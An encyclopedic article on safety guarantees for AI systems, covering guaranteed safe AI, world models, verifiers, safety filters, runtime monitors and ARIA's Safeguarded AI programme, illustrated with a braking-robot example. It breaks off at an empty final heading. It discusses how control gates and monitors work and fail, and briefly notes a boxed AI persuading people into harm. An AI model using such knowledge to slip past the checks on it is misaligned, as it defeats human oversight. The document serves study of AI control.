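# Safety guarantees for AI systems with and without a model of the system being constrained

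## What a safety guarantee says and what counts as a model

A safety guarantee for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a claim that a specified property holds, always or with a given probability, under explicit assumptions. For example, a delivery robot might be guaranteed never to hit a stationary object, provided that its brakes work and its sensors report every object in its path. Regulators have long demanded rigorous evidence of this kind for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Such evidence is harder to produce for AI systems because much of their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote, and many of them act in surroundings that nobody has described completely.

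Most of the methods come from control theory and reinforcement learning. Control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and industrial robots, derives its guarantees from equations that describe the machine. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, starts from data and usually needs no such equations. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of both fields, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) credit reinforcement learning with greater adaptability and control theory with firmer guarantees. They add that any guarantee ultimately derives from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement.

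Researchers disagree about how much one has to assume. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that strong guarantees for advanced AI need a world model, which explicitly describes how the AI's outputs change the world and lets people check claims against that description. Other researchers rely on black-box methods, which use only a system's inputs and outputs. Either way, the guarantee concerns a constrained system, meaning the AI system and the part of the world it acts on.

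### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose a robot crosses a warehouse at 2 m/s and brakes when an obstacle is 0.8 m away. The brakes take 0.1 s to act, and the robot covers 0.2 m in that time. Braking from speed v at a constant deceleration b then takes a further v²/(2b), which is 0.5 m on a dry floor, where b is 4 m/s², and 1 m on a wet floor, where b is 2 m/s². On the dry floor, the robot stops after 0.7 m, 0.1 m short of the obstacle. On the wet floor, it needs 1.2 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s. Every run includes one such stop, and the floor is wet in 1 run out of 10,000.

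Any guarantee about this robot has three parts: a property, a strength and a set of assumptions. The property is whatever must hold, and a precise statement of it is a safety specification. Choosing a specification takes care because even "does not collide" can mean several things. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved several versions of it with a computer theorem prover, using a stopping rule that includes the sum above as a special case. Under what they call passive safety, the robot never hits anything while it is moving, though it may stop directly in the path of a vehicle that can no longer stop. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave other vehicles room to brake. This stronger property needs more assumptions. Passive safety needs only an upper limit on obstacles' speed, whereas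 the friendly version also needs their minimum braking power and maximum reaction time.

Specifications also differ in whether they cover a controller's outputs or the outcomes that follow. "The robot brakes whenever its sensor reads less than 0.8 m" relates the controller's inputs to its outputs, so an engineer can check it by examining the controller alone. "The robot does not hit the obstacle" relates inputs to outcomes. On the wet floor, the controller satisfies the first specification, but the robot still crashes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only claims about inputs and outputs.

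A guarantee's strength is whether it holds always, with probability 1 minus δ (where δ is a small permitted chance of failure), or on average. Its assumptions connect the statement to reality. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) separates an abstract guarantee, which holds of a model and the data behind it, from an operational guarantee, which holds of a real machine in its real surroundings. The operational guarantee follows if the abstract guarantee is true and every assumption is satisfied. For example, "stops within 0.7 m" is a theorem about machines that brake at 4 m/s². The theorem is still true when the floor is wet, but it no longer applies to the robot, which can't brake that hard there.

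Li and colleagues also found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees in 104 papers on controlled physical systems from 2014 to 2024. Modelling assumptions, such as the claim that a simplified description matches the machine, made up 53.8% of the labels they assigned to assumptions, and assumptions about sensing and perception made up 8.5%. The second figure looks low, because a robot with a short enough stopping distance can still hit an obstacle that its sensor misses.

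### Always, probably or on average

Brunke and colleagues sort safety guarantees into three levels by strength. They describe safety with a constraint function c, which depends on the machine's state, the command it receives and random disturbances. The machine is safe when c is zero or negative. For the braking robot, c can be the stopping distance minus 0.8 m, which is −0.1 m on the dry floor and +0.4 m on the wet one.

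| Level | Condition | The braking robot |
|---|---|---|
| III, hard | c ≤ 0 at every time step | Fails, because a wet floor is possible |
| II, probabilistic | Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p | Holds for any p up to 0.9999 |
| I, soft | A penalty for violations, or a limit d on the expected total cost of a run | Meets any limit of at least 0.0001 collisions per run |

Level I covers both penalties and limits on expected cost. A penalty discourages violations during training but doesn't guarantee a bound on how many remain. A limit on expected cost is a mathematical condition, but it applies only to the average.

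The meaning of the probabilistic level also depends on the period it covers. The condition in the table applies to each time step separately, whereas Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the machine to stay in its safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 minus δ. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, a run of 1,000 steps is safe throughout only about 37% of the time.

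Even a guarantee that holds with probability 1 can allow some damage. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a formulation in which the total cost of a run must stay below a threshold with probability 1. This rules out the occasional disastrous run but allows every run to do damage up to the threshold. Where any damage is unacceptable, the threshold has to be zero.

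### Why averages say little about catastrophic failures

A catastrophic failure is one that nobody can undo or compensate for, so even one is too many. Limits on average harm suit damage that adds up gradually, such as tyre wear or wasted electricity, where a few light days can offset a heavy one. Most constrained reinforcement learning nevertheless limits an average. *SteinGate* (2026) describes how a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, can stay within such a limit despite rare catastrophic failures if a large number of safe episodes offset them.

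A small example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) quantifies the difference. At each step the system may go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which earns nothing and does no more damage. If damage must stay at or below 5 with probability 1, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with exactly 5 units of damage. If only the expected damage must stay at or below c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time, which is 5/6 for c = 5. The average damage is again 5 units, but one episode in six does none, about 16% do 10 units or more, and 2.6% do 20 or more.

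The same thing happens in larger tasks. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports policies whose average cost stayed within budget in three simulated navigation tasks, although the average cost of their worst 10% of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

Mestres and colleagues note that a suitable choice of cost makes a limit on expected cost imply a limit on the probability of failure, although the two are not equivalent. If each unsafe step adds one to the cost, any run that goes wrong has a cost of at least one, so an expected cost below δ means the probability of a bad run is also below δ. A probability below δ does not guarantee an expected cost below δ, because a single bad run may contain fifty unsafe steps. This approach is adequate only if the limit is as small as the chance of disaster that people are willing to accept, and limits set for ordinary wear are much larger.

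A failure that is unlikely on any single run can become likely over many runs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the example of a language model that responds safely throughout a small trial but reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. If each query has probability p of carrying a risk above some threshold, the probability that at least one of n independent queries does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). For the braking robot, the chance of at least one collision in n runs is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 1% for 100 runs, 63% for 10,000 and more than 99% for 50,000. Fifty such robots, each making a hundred runs a day, would complete 50,000 runs in ten days.

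The overall rate also doesn't show which conditions cause the failures. The robot that collides once in 10,000 runs never crashes on dry floors and always crashes on wet ones, but the rate would be the same if every run were equally risky. An engineer who knew about the wet floors could fix the problem by having the robot brake earlier. To discover the problem, they would need either a description of the floor or a test on a wet one.

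### A model of the AI or a model of the world

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a design. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists its three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. "Without a model" can therefore mean without a model of the AI or without a model of its environment. The result is a yes or no on whether the property holds, and a no usually comes with an example of how it fails.

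Models of the system and of its environment are both hard to supply. In traditional verification the system is a program or a circuit, which engineers know exactly. A deep neural network trained on millions of examples is much harder to reduce to a form that a verifier can handle, and it may change as new data arrive. As for the environment, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the variables that matter for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. The traditional remedy is to let the model include more behaviour than the real environment can produce, but they expect that in traffic this would cause so many false alarms that the verification would be useless.

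The two gaps are independent. If a neural network that nobody can interpret replaces the braking robot's controller, the stopping-distance formula still applies, and a simple program could check each command against it and brake whenever the network fails to. If instead the controller is three lines of readable code but nobody has measured the floor, every detail of the AI is known, but the guarantee about collisions no longer holds. The proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues fits the first case, because it lets the AI stay opaque as long as the verifier can show, relative to the world model, that the AI's outputs meet the specification.

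The field's terms blur this distinction. "Model-free" reinforcement learning lacks an explicit model of the world's dynamics, regardless of how much its users know about the learned policy. "Black box" often refers to the AI, but in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), which concerns robots controlled by large language models, it means the function that governs how the robot moves.

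### From equations of motion to the assumption of resemblance

Having or lacking a world model is also a matter of degree. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) describes a scale that Brunke and colleagues used to arrange safe learning methods. It runs from fully known dynamics, through prior knowledge of a linear or otherwise structured form, to unknown dynamics. The braking robot example shows what each kind of knowledge makes possible.

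With the full equations of motion and the braking rate for the floor it is on, the robot can compute its stopping distance exactly. It starts braking at a distance of just over 0.7 m on a dry floor and just over 1.2 m on a wet one.

Engineers often know the form of the equations but only a range for the unknown quantities. If the braking rate never falls below 2 m/s², a robot that always brakes at slightly more than 1.2 m is safe on every floor in the range, and the engineer doesn't need to know how often each floor occurs. This is an example of robust control, a branch of control theory in which engineers design for the worst disturbance within a known bound. It gives a hard guarantee, but the robot brakes half a metre too early in 9,999 runs out of 10,000.

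A Lipschitz constant is weaker still. It limits how fast a quantity can change as its input changes. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if the difference between f(z₁) and f(z₂) is never more than L times the distance between z₁ and z₂. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses such a constant to extend measurements to nearby states without a model. Suppose nobody knows the stopping formula, but everyone accepts that the stopping distance grows by at most 0.5 m for each 1 m/s² of lost braking. If a test on the dry floor gives 0.7 m, the stopping distance is at most 0.8 m on any floor with a braking rate of at least 3.8 m/s². The same reasoning gives a limit of 1.7 m for the wet floor, which is valid but 0.5 m above the true figure of 1.2 m.

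*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) says that a method which needs a Lipschitz constant is "not completely model-free", though it requires much less than the full dynamics. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) argues that the constant is more intuitive than the main alternative, a bound on a more abstract measure of a function's complexity. It also notes that without any prior knowledge, nobody could choose a first experiment and be confident that it is safe.

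Both works suggest that the constant can be estimated from data, but the estimate may not hold outside the tested conditions. An engineer who had tested only floors with braking rates between 3.5 and 4 m/s² would see the stopping distance change by at most about 0.16 m for each 1 m/s² change in braking rate. Applying that estimate to the wet floor gives a stopping distance of at most 1.03 m, which is 17 cm too short, so the robot would crash even though the guarantee is mathematically sound.

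Methods that present the world as a black box may rely on several such pieces of knowledge at once. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots* treats the dynamics as unknown but assumes that they are smooth, that a Lipschitz constant exists, and that the robot can brake to a complete stop within a known number of time steps. For the warehouse robot, that last assumption is close to what the guarantee is supposed to establish.

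At the far end of the scale, the only assumption is that future cases resemble past ones. Statisticians usually make the stricter assumption that past and future runs are independent draws from the same distribution. An observer who accepts this can estimate the collision rate from a record of past runs without knowing anything about floors or brakes. This is level 0 on the scale of world models that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, where assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the implementation.

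Guarantees generally get weaker as prior knowledge shrinks. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) found that most model-based methods give strict guarantees, while model-free ones give probabilistic or confidence bounds. Brunke and colleagues likewise assign level II or III to methods that start from a model of the robot, and level I to reinforcement learning that only encourages safety.

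### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions the data came from and the conditions the system operates in. It directly violates the assumption that the two resemble each other. Li and colleagues use "no distribution shift" as their worked example of an assumption because it relates the real machine, its surroundings, the model and the data set. When it fails, they write, the confidence levels from a monitor calibrated on the old data can no longer be trusted.

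The system's own presence can cause the shift. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. This record supports a low failure rate only until human drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and conclude that one should assume shift will occur.

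If the braking robot's warehouse starts mopping its floors during working hours, so that 1 run in 20 is wet, the collision rate rises by a factor of 500, although neither the robot nor its controller has changed. Any estimate from the old record no longer holds. A robot designed for the worst case, which always starts braking at a distance of slightly more than 1.2 m, is as safe as before, because its guarantee never depended on how often the floor was wet. But if a freezer leaks and covers the floor with ice, the robot brakes at only 1 m/s² and needs 2.2 m to stop, so the worst-case design fails too.

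Li and colleagues require that an assumption be falsifiable. Statistical tests for distribution shift exist, but they are slow to detect changes in rare conditions. If wet floors went from 1 run in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the robot would typically complete hundreds of runs before it encountered one. Unless something measured how slippery the floor was, the first sign of the change would be a collision.

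## Proving safety against an explicit world model

An engineer who knows how hard the robot can brake on the warehouse floor can calculate its stopping distance for every run, including untested ones. Dalrymple and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a general framework they call guaranteed safe AI.

In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, uses civil engineering to show what a safety guarantee should look like. She recalls that in the 1870s about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years. Today an engineer can state both a probability and the conditions under which it holds: a particular bridge has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in ten years, provided that its load stays below a limit.

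### From a proposed action to a certificate

In guaranteed safe AI, the AI proposes an output, which may be a single command or a policy for a whole run. The world model then gives the possible consequences of that output. For the braking robot, the world model is the equation of motion, with a braking rate that may take any value from 4 m/s² upward. The safety specification concerns outcomes, so engineers write it in the world model's terms. Here it requires that the robot's distance from the obstacle never fall below zero.

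The verifier then checks the output against the specification. It must show that every run the world model allows is acceptable, or that the probability of an unacceptable run is below an agreed threshold. If the check succeeds, the system uses the output. Otherwise, it blocks the output or hands control to a simpler backup.

The AI may have its own model of the world in its learned parameters, but nobody can read it reliably. The framework's world model is separate from the AI, so people can inspect and criticise it. Ammann contrasts this arrangement with older proposals for "boxing" an AI, which would limit its channels to the world, for example by letting it only answer questions. A boxed AI could still persuade people to do harmful things. Guaranteed safe AI instead puts a gate between the AI and the world, and an output passes only after the verifier has checked its consequences.

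To show that an output is acceptable, the verifier can use a certificate, a mathematical object from which the safety property follows. Finding a certificate may be very hard, but checking one is usually easy. Max Tegmark points out in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that a proof checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only 350 lines of Python. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the certificate, but people still need to trust the checker, the world model and the specification.

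### A barrier function for the braking robot

A barrier function is one kind of certificate. It assigns each state of the system a number that is non-negative only in safe states and that the controller can keep from turning negative. If the number starts non-negative and the controller keeps it that way, the system stays in safe states.

The state of the braking robot consists of three quantities. Let d be its distance from the obstacle in metres and v its speed in metres per second. Let τ be the time that the brakes would still need before they act, which is 0.1 s until the controller orders braking and then counts down to zero. A suitable barrier function is

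B = d − vτ − v²/8.

The term vτ is the distance the robot covers before its brakes act, and v²/8 is its braking distance at 4 m/s². B is thus the gap that would remain if the robot sent the brake command immediately and then slowed at exactly 4 m/s².

The proof has four steps:

1. Neither v nor τ is ever negative, so d is always at least as large as B. As long as B is positive, the robot has not reached the obstacle.
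2. When the controller orders braking, d is 0.8, v is 2 and τ is 0.1, so B = 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1.
3. During the next 0.1 s, the robot keeps its speed. Both d and vτ shrink by v metres per second, so B stays at 0.1.
4. Once the brakes act, the speed falls at some rate a, which the world model puts at 4 m/s² or more. Now d shrinks at rate v and v²/8 shrinks at rate va/4, so B changes at rate v(a/4 − 1). This is zero if a is exactly 4 and positive if a is larger, so B never drops below 0.1.

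The robot therefore stops at least 10 cm from the obstacle. The proof covers every braking rate from 4 m/s² upward, including rates that vary during the stop, whereas a finite series of tests could cover only some of them.

The proof does not depend on how the controller decides when to brake. Suppose a neural network now chooses, every hundredth of a second, whether to drive on at 2 m/s or brake to a stop. An engineer can add a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones. Driving on for one more step lowers B by 0.02 m. If that step would make B negative, the filter applies the brakes instead. The robot then never hits the obstacle, whatever the network outputs, because the proof relies only on the equation of motion, the braking rate and a working filter.

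### Why the argument for a world model is hard to avoid

Dalrymple and colleagues argue for a world model because it links an AI's outputs to their outcomes. A verifier that examines only the AI cannot draw conclusions about collisions, for example, without a premise about what each command does in the world, which the world model supplies.

Some useful properties can be proved without a world model. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the example of adversarial robustness, which for an image classifier can mean that its answer stays the same when someone slightly alters the picture. Tegmark describes another example, in which a neural network learned to add binary numbers and an automated tool turned what it had learned into a readable Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just the ones in the training data. The proof required a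 description of the learned algorithm but not of the world, because addition is purely a relation between inputs and outputs.

Physical safety depends on the robot's surroundings as well as its inputs and outputs. Until the brakes act, the robot's sensor readings and commands are the same on a wet floor as on a dry one, so no property of those readings and commands can distinguish the run that ends in a crash from the safe one.

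Tests in the real world record outcomes without needing a world model, but Dalrymple objects that they cover only a finite set of questions or situations. A failure proves that a problem exists, but passing every test is weak evidence about prompts outside the set. Users also build language models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, which multiplies the conditions that evaluators would have to try. Dalrymple wants a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. Testers can't try them all, so someone has to prove the limit, and the proof needs a description of how the world behaves.

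The argument is convincing for guarantees of that form, but some useful claims about outcomes don't need equations of motion. Estimating the collision rate from past runs requires only the weaker assumption that future runs will resemble them, although the estimate describes the average run rather than every starting condition. In the interview, Ammann says a world model is one way to get beyond testing, but may not be the only one.

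### How good the world model and the verifier have to be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5. Higher levels justify more confidence but are generally harder to reach.

| Level | World model | What it could be for the braking robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data and the design | A controller trained on past runs |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts where the robot will stop |
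| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that experts wrote | A system that proposes many braking laws, including the engineers' own |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The stopping formula, with a range of braking rates that engineers have reviewed |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics | A range of braking rates derived from the physics of rubber and concrete |
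| 5 | No particular model, because the specification holds in all possible worlds | Unavailable, because some possible floors have no grip at all |

Level 0 is outside the framework because it has no explicit world model for a verifier to use. At level 1, a verifier can check predicted outcomes, but nobody can read the simulator to see whether it covers wet floors. At level 3, experts can read the model and check this. Level 5 requires a guarantee to hold in every possible world, which can't be met for claims about collisions but can be for some narrower restrictions on an AI's outputs.

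Verifiers have their own scale, which runs from no quantitative guarantee at 0, through testing, to formal proof at 10. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple accepted levels 7 to 9 for the machine learning work to be funded. In an earlier version, Dalrymple had asked for sound bounds, which are limits that the probability of failure under the world model cannot exceed. The revised version also allowed estimates that are correct only asymptotically, approaching the true value as computation grows. Methods that produce such estimates had to include adversarial training, in which developers look for cases that break the system.

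The difference matters most for rare failures. Suppose the world model includes a wet floor in 1 run out of 10,000, and a verifier estimates the risk by simulating 1,000 runs. About 90% of the time, none of the simulated floors will be wet, and the estimated risk will be zero. With enough simulated runs, the estimate would converge to the correct value, but the verifier can't tell from the first 1,000 how far off the estimate is. A sound bound would be at least 1 in 10,000 from the start.

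### Sound models and exact models

No world model matches reality in every detail. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a guarantee needs a sound model rather than an exact one. A model is sound if it allows everything that can really happen, even if it also allows more. Ammann's example is a model that specifies only that a system's temperature is below 50 degrees. If the temperature never reaches 50, a proof that relies on this limit is valid even though the model is vague. "The floor allows braking at 4 m/s² or more" likewise gives a limit without an exact value.

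Ammann also wants world models to distinguish uncertainty with known probabilities, such as how often the floor is wet, from uncertainty to which nobody can assign probabilities, such as how slippery an untested cleaning fluid will be. A model could set the chance of a wet floor at 1 in 10,000 and leave the braking rate on wet floors unspecified. It would still support a proof that the robot collides in at most 1 run out of 10,000, because the proof can assume that every run on a wet floor ends in a collision.

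A model can be good enough for excellent performance without being sound. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the developers approximated with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had certified how large the approximation's error could be. That was acceptable because losing a point does little harm, but a guarantee against injury would need a certified limit on the error.

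Critics doubt that anyone could write a sound model of something like human psychology. Ammann accepts that today's verified systems take a lot of labour to build and are simpler than those the framework is meant for. The reply is that AI will speed up the modelling, but this is a forecast about AI progress rather than a property of the framework.

### When the model is wrong for a moment

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the world model accumulate. If the model has probability ε of failing to cover what happens in a single time step, and the errors are independent, the probability that it holds throughout n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the probability that the model holds for 10,000 steps is about 37%. A robot whose controller takes ten steps a second would reach 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. Raising the probability to 99% over the same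 number of steps would require an ε of about 1 in a million.

The 37% is the probability that the proof applies from start to finish. The robot's chance of staying safe is higher, since many errors do no harm. For example, a slippery patch doesn't matter if the robot crosses it at constant speed with nothing ahead. But if the errors may depend on one another, the probability that the model holds throughout is guaranteed only to be at least 1 − nε, which here is zero.

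One remedy is to shorten the period the guarantee covers. Ammann quotes a suggestion from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that operators deploy a system for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. The formula gives 99% over 100 steps, but 37% over 100 such periods in a row if each new approval relies on the same flawed model. Short periods improve the overall figure only if operators use their observations to correct the model, or stop in time when it no longer fits.

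Ammann therefore recommends a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the world model allows and switches to a more cautious controller when the two disagree. For the braking robot, this switch can come too late. On the wet floor, the brakes slow the robot at only 2 m/s², which the model rules out, so a monitor could detect the error as soon as braking starts. By then the robot is 0.6 m from the obstacle and needs 1 m to stop. B starts to fall and reaches zero while the robot is still 0.4 m away and moving at about 1.8 m/s. No backup that relies on the same brakes can prevent the crash, even if the monitor detects the error immediately. A short brake test at the start of each run would reveal a uniformly wet floor early enough.

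The black-box simplex architecture deals with timing by including the backup in what the verifier checks. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, runs the system as long as a simpler baseline controller, the backup, could still bring it back to safety. The verifier only has to look a few steps ahead and confirm that the system will remain recoverable, rather than prove that the advanced controller is safe over a whole run. The safety filter with the barrier function likewise lets the network keep driving only while braking would still avoid the obstacle. Both methods depend on a correct model of what the backup can do.

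### Learning many world models instead of writing one

Unlike a braking formula, a world model of a hospital or a city would involve too many causes and effects for people to write down. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes that an AI learn the model from data. Since the data usually fit more than one explanation, the AI would learn a probability distribution over many possible world models. It would weight each model by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it accounts for the data.

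Suppose an AI starts with two models of the warehouse and gives them equal weight. In one the floor is always dry, and in the other it is wet in 1 run out of 10,000. After 1,000 dry runs, the second model still has 47.5% of the weight, because 1,000 dry runs are likely under that model too. Even after 50,000 dry runs, it has about 0.7%. An AI that kept only the best-fitting model would have discarded the second model and put the risk of a collision at zero.

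After 1,000 dry runs, a verifier could average the risk over the two models, which gives about 1 collision in 21,000 runs. It could also use the most pessimistic model that is still plausible, which gives 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues take the second, more cautious approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), deriving limits on the probability of harm by searching for hypotheses that are pessimistic but still plausible given the data. A guardrail could then reject any action whose limit is too high.

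The approach protects against overconfidence in a single model, but it can only account for the models it considers. If none of them includes the possibility of a wet floor, more runs on dry floors will not add it. Large problems also have too many possible models for a computer to weigh one by one, so a neural network would have to approximate the distribution. Its answers would then be correct only in the limit of enough training, which is a weaker guarantee than a sound bound. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* ends with open problems that must be solved before the theory can produce a practical guardrail.

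In 2025, Bengio and colleagues developed the idea into a design for Scientist AI, a system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own. One of its intended uses is to check the actions of other AI systems. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to build it.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme's 2024 thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let an autonomous AI act only within agreed limits. Building the gatekeeper would also require AI. Some AI models would help experts write world models and specifications, others would search for proofs, and a training process would turn a powerful model into a controller that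 a verifier could check.

The thesis divided the work into three areas, each answering a common objection. The first would produce tools for modelling and proof, to show that people can specify safety in the real world. The second would train a controller that had proven limits on its risk and outperformed uncertified controllers, at least in simulation. The third would use such systems in fields like electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials, to show that organisations would adopt them. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams took up the work on applications, with Oxford researchers leading two of the projects.

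Dalrymple also hoped to change how governments and companies deal with one another. According to the thesis, it could become rational for developers to agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if they could make the approach work in under 15 years and meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would bring in. The programme was meant to provide evidence that both conditions were realistic.

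In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine learning area. Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop seemed likely to arrive soon without it. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. ARIA decided instead to broaden the tools so that the next generation of general AI models could use them.

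Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann writes that ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning to the tools because of the speed of AI progress. The thesis also reports that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme concentrated on making society more resilient.

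ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, but let existing projects finish. The round was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat access. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Safer access reduces the danger less when anyone can get a powerful model another way.

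The new thesis starts with cybersecurity. AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it, and AI is getting better at finding ways to attack it. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, as evidence that proofs can help. Formally verified components, including the small operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, among them a crewed helicopter. The work such proofs require has grown disproportionately with the size of the system, and the programme's bet is that AI can do most of it.

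Dalrymple also turned to software because faster AI progress means that the programme has to have an effect sooner, and results come more quickly in information technology than in physical industries. Another reason was that people will need ways to oversee AI systems that carry out long research tasks by themselves. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. These connections once ran on dedicated wires and now run over the internet.

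ARIA offered £20 million for this work in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* and has since committed £22 million to eight projects. The projects' targets range from the containment of AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

A world model is also easier to write for cybersecurity, although ARIA doesn't list this among its reasons. Engineers can state exactly what each instruction in a program is supposed to do, whereas nobody has a comparable description of a city's traffic. The main uncertainties are the hardware and the attacker. In its *Safeguarded AI* funding call, ARIA asks teams to state their assumptions and their threat model, which is a description of what an attacker can do. Success would be strong evidence that AI can produce proofs at scale, but much weaker evidence that anyone can write a sound model of a complicated physical setting, which the original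 programme set out to test.

The revised thesis keeps energy, transport and medical devices as later goals, but the programme ends in late 2027. One of the open questions Ammann lists is how fast AI-assisted proof can spread from cybersecurity to such areas.

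## How proofs fail when the model or the specification is wrong

If a proof is correct, the remaining risk lies in its assumptions. When the braking robot crashes on the wet floor, the theorem about its stopping distance is still true, but it assumes a floor with more grip.

The robot can also crash when the world model is right. Suppose the floor is dry, but the software that passes sensor readings to the controller delivers them 0.1 s late. The controller starts braking when the reading is 0.8 m, but the true distance is 0.6 m. The robot needs 0.7 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s.

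The specification can also be wrong. "Whenever the robot has stopped, its speed is zero" is true of every robot, including one that has stopped against the obstacle. A verifier would accept a proof of it, but that proof would not rule out any behavior.

### Bugs in verified software

The best-documented failures come from software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar). Each system stores copies of the same data on several computers and has to keep the copies consistent even when messages arrive late or computers crash. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, writing test cases and deliberately disturbing the network and the disks.

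| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that a single read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when only part had arrived |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in Chapar tested a condition that always held at that point |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported success, even for a program that asserted a falsehood |

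The other specification bug was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, but a payment should go through only once. IronFleet handled duplicates correctly, but the program still passed verification after the researchers changed seven lines to disable that feature. The developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include handling duplicates. Whether this was a bug depends on what users expect, which no verifier can check.

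One of Verdi's crashes came from code that a tool had generated from the verified source. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of stack memory while listing the entries the first had missed. The proof established which list the function would return, but did not cover the memory needed to build it.

The proofs did work where they applied. In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, while bug reports for four unverified systems listed 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems had many more features and users. They explain the absence of protocol bugs by noting that a verified component fails only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification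 or the verifier.

The bugs also clustered in a small area, typically a few hundred lines where verified code met unverified components. The researchers wrote tests for this boundary, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

The operating-system core seL4 is the best-known success. In helicopter tests for DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, it mainly kept programs on the same computer apart. Testers who already controlled one program could not use it to reach the flight controls. The proofs covered the software but not the rotor, the weather or the pilot.

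### Verified neural networks and rounding errors

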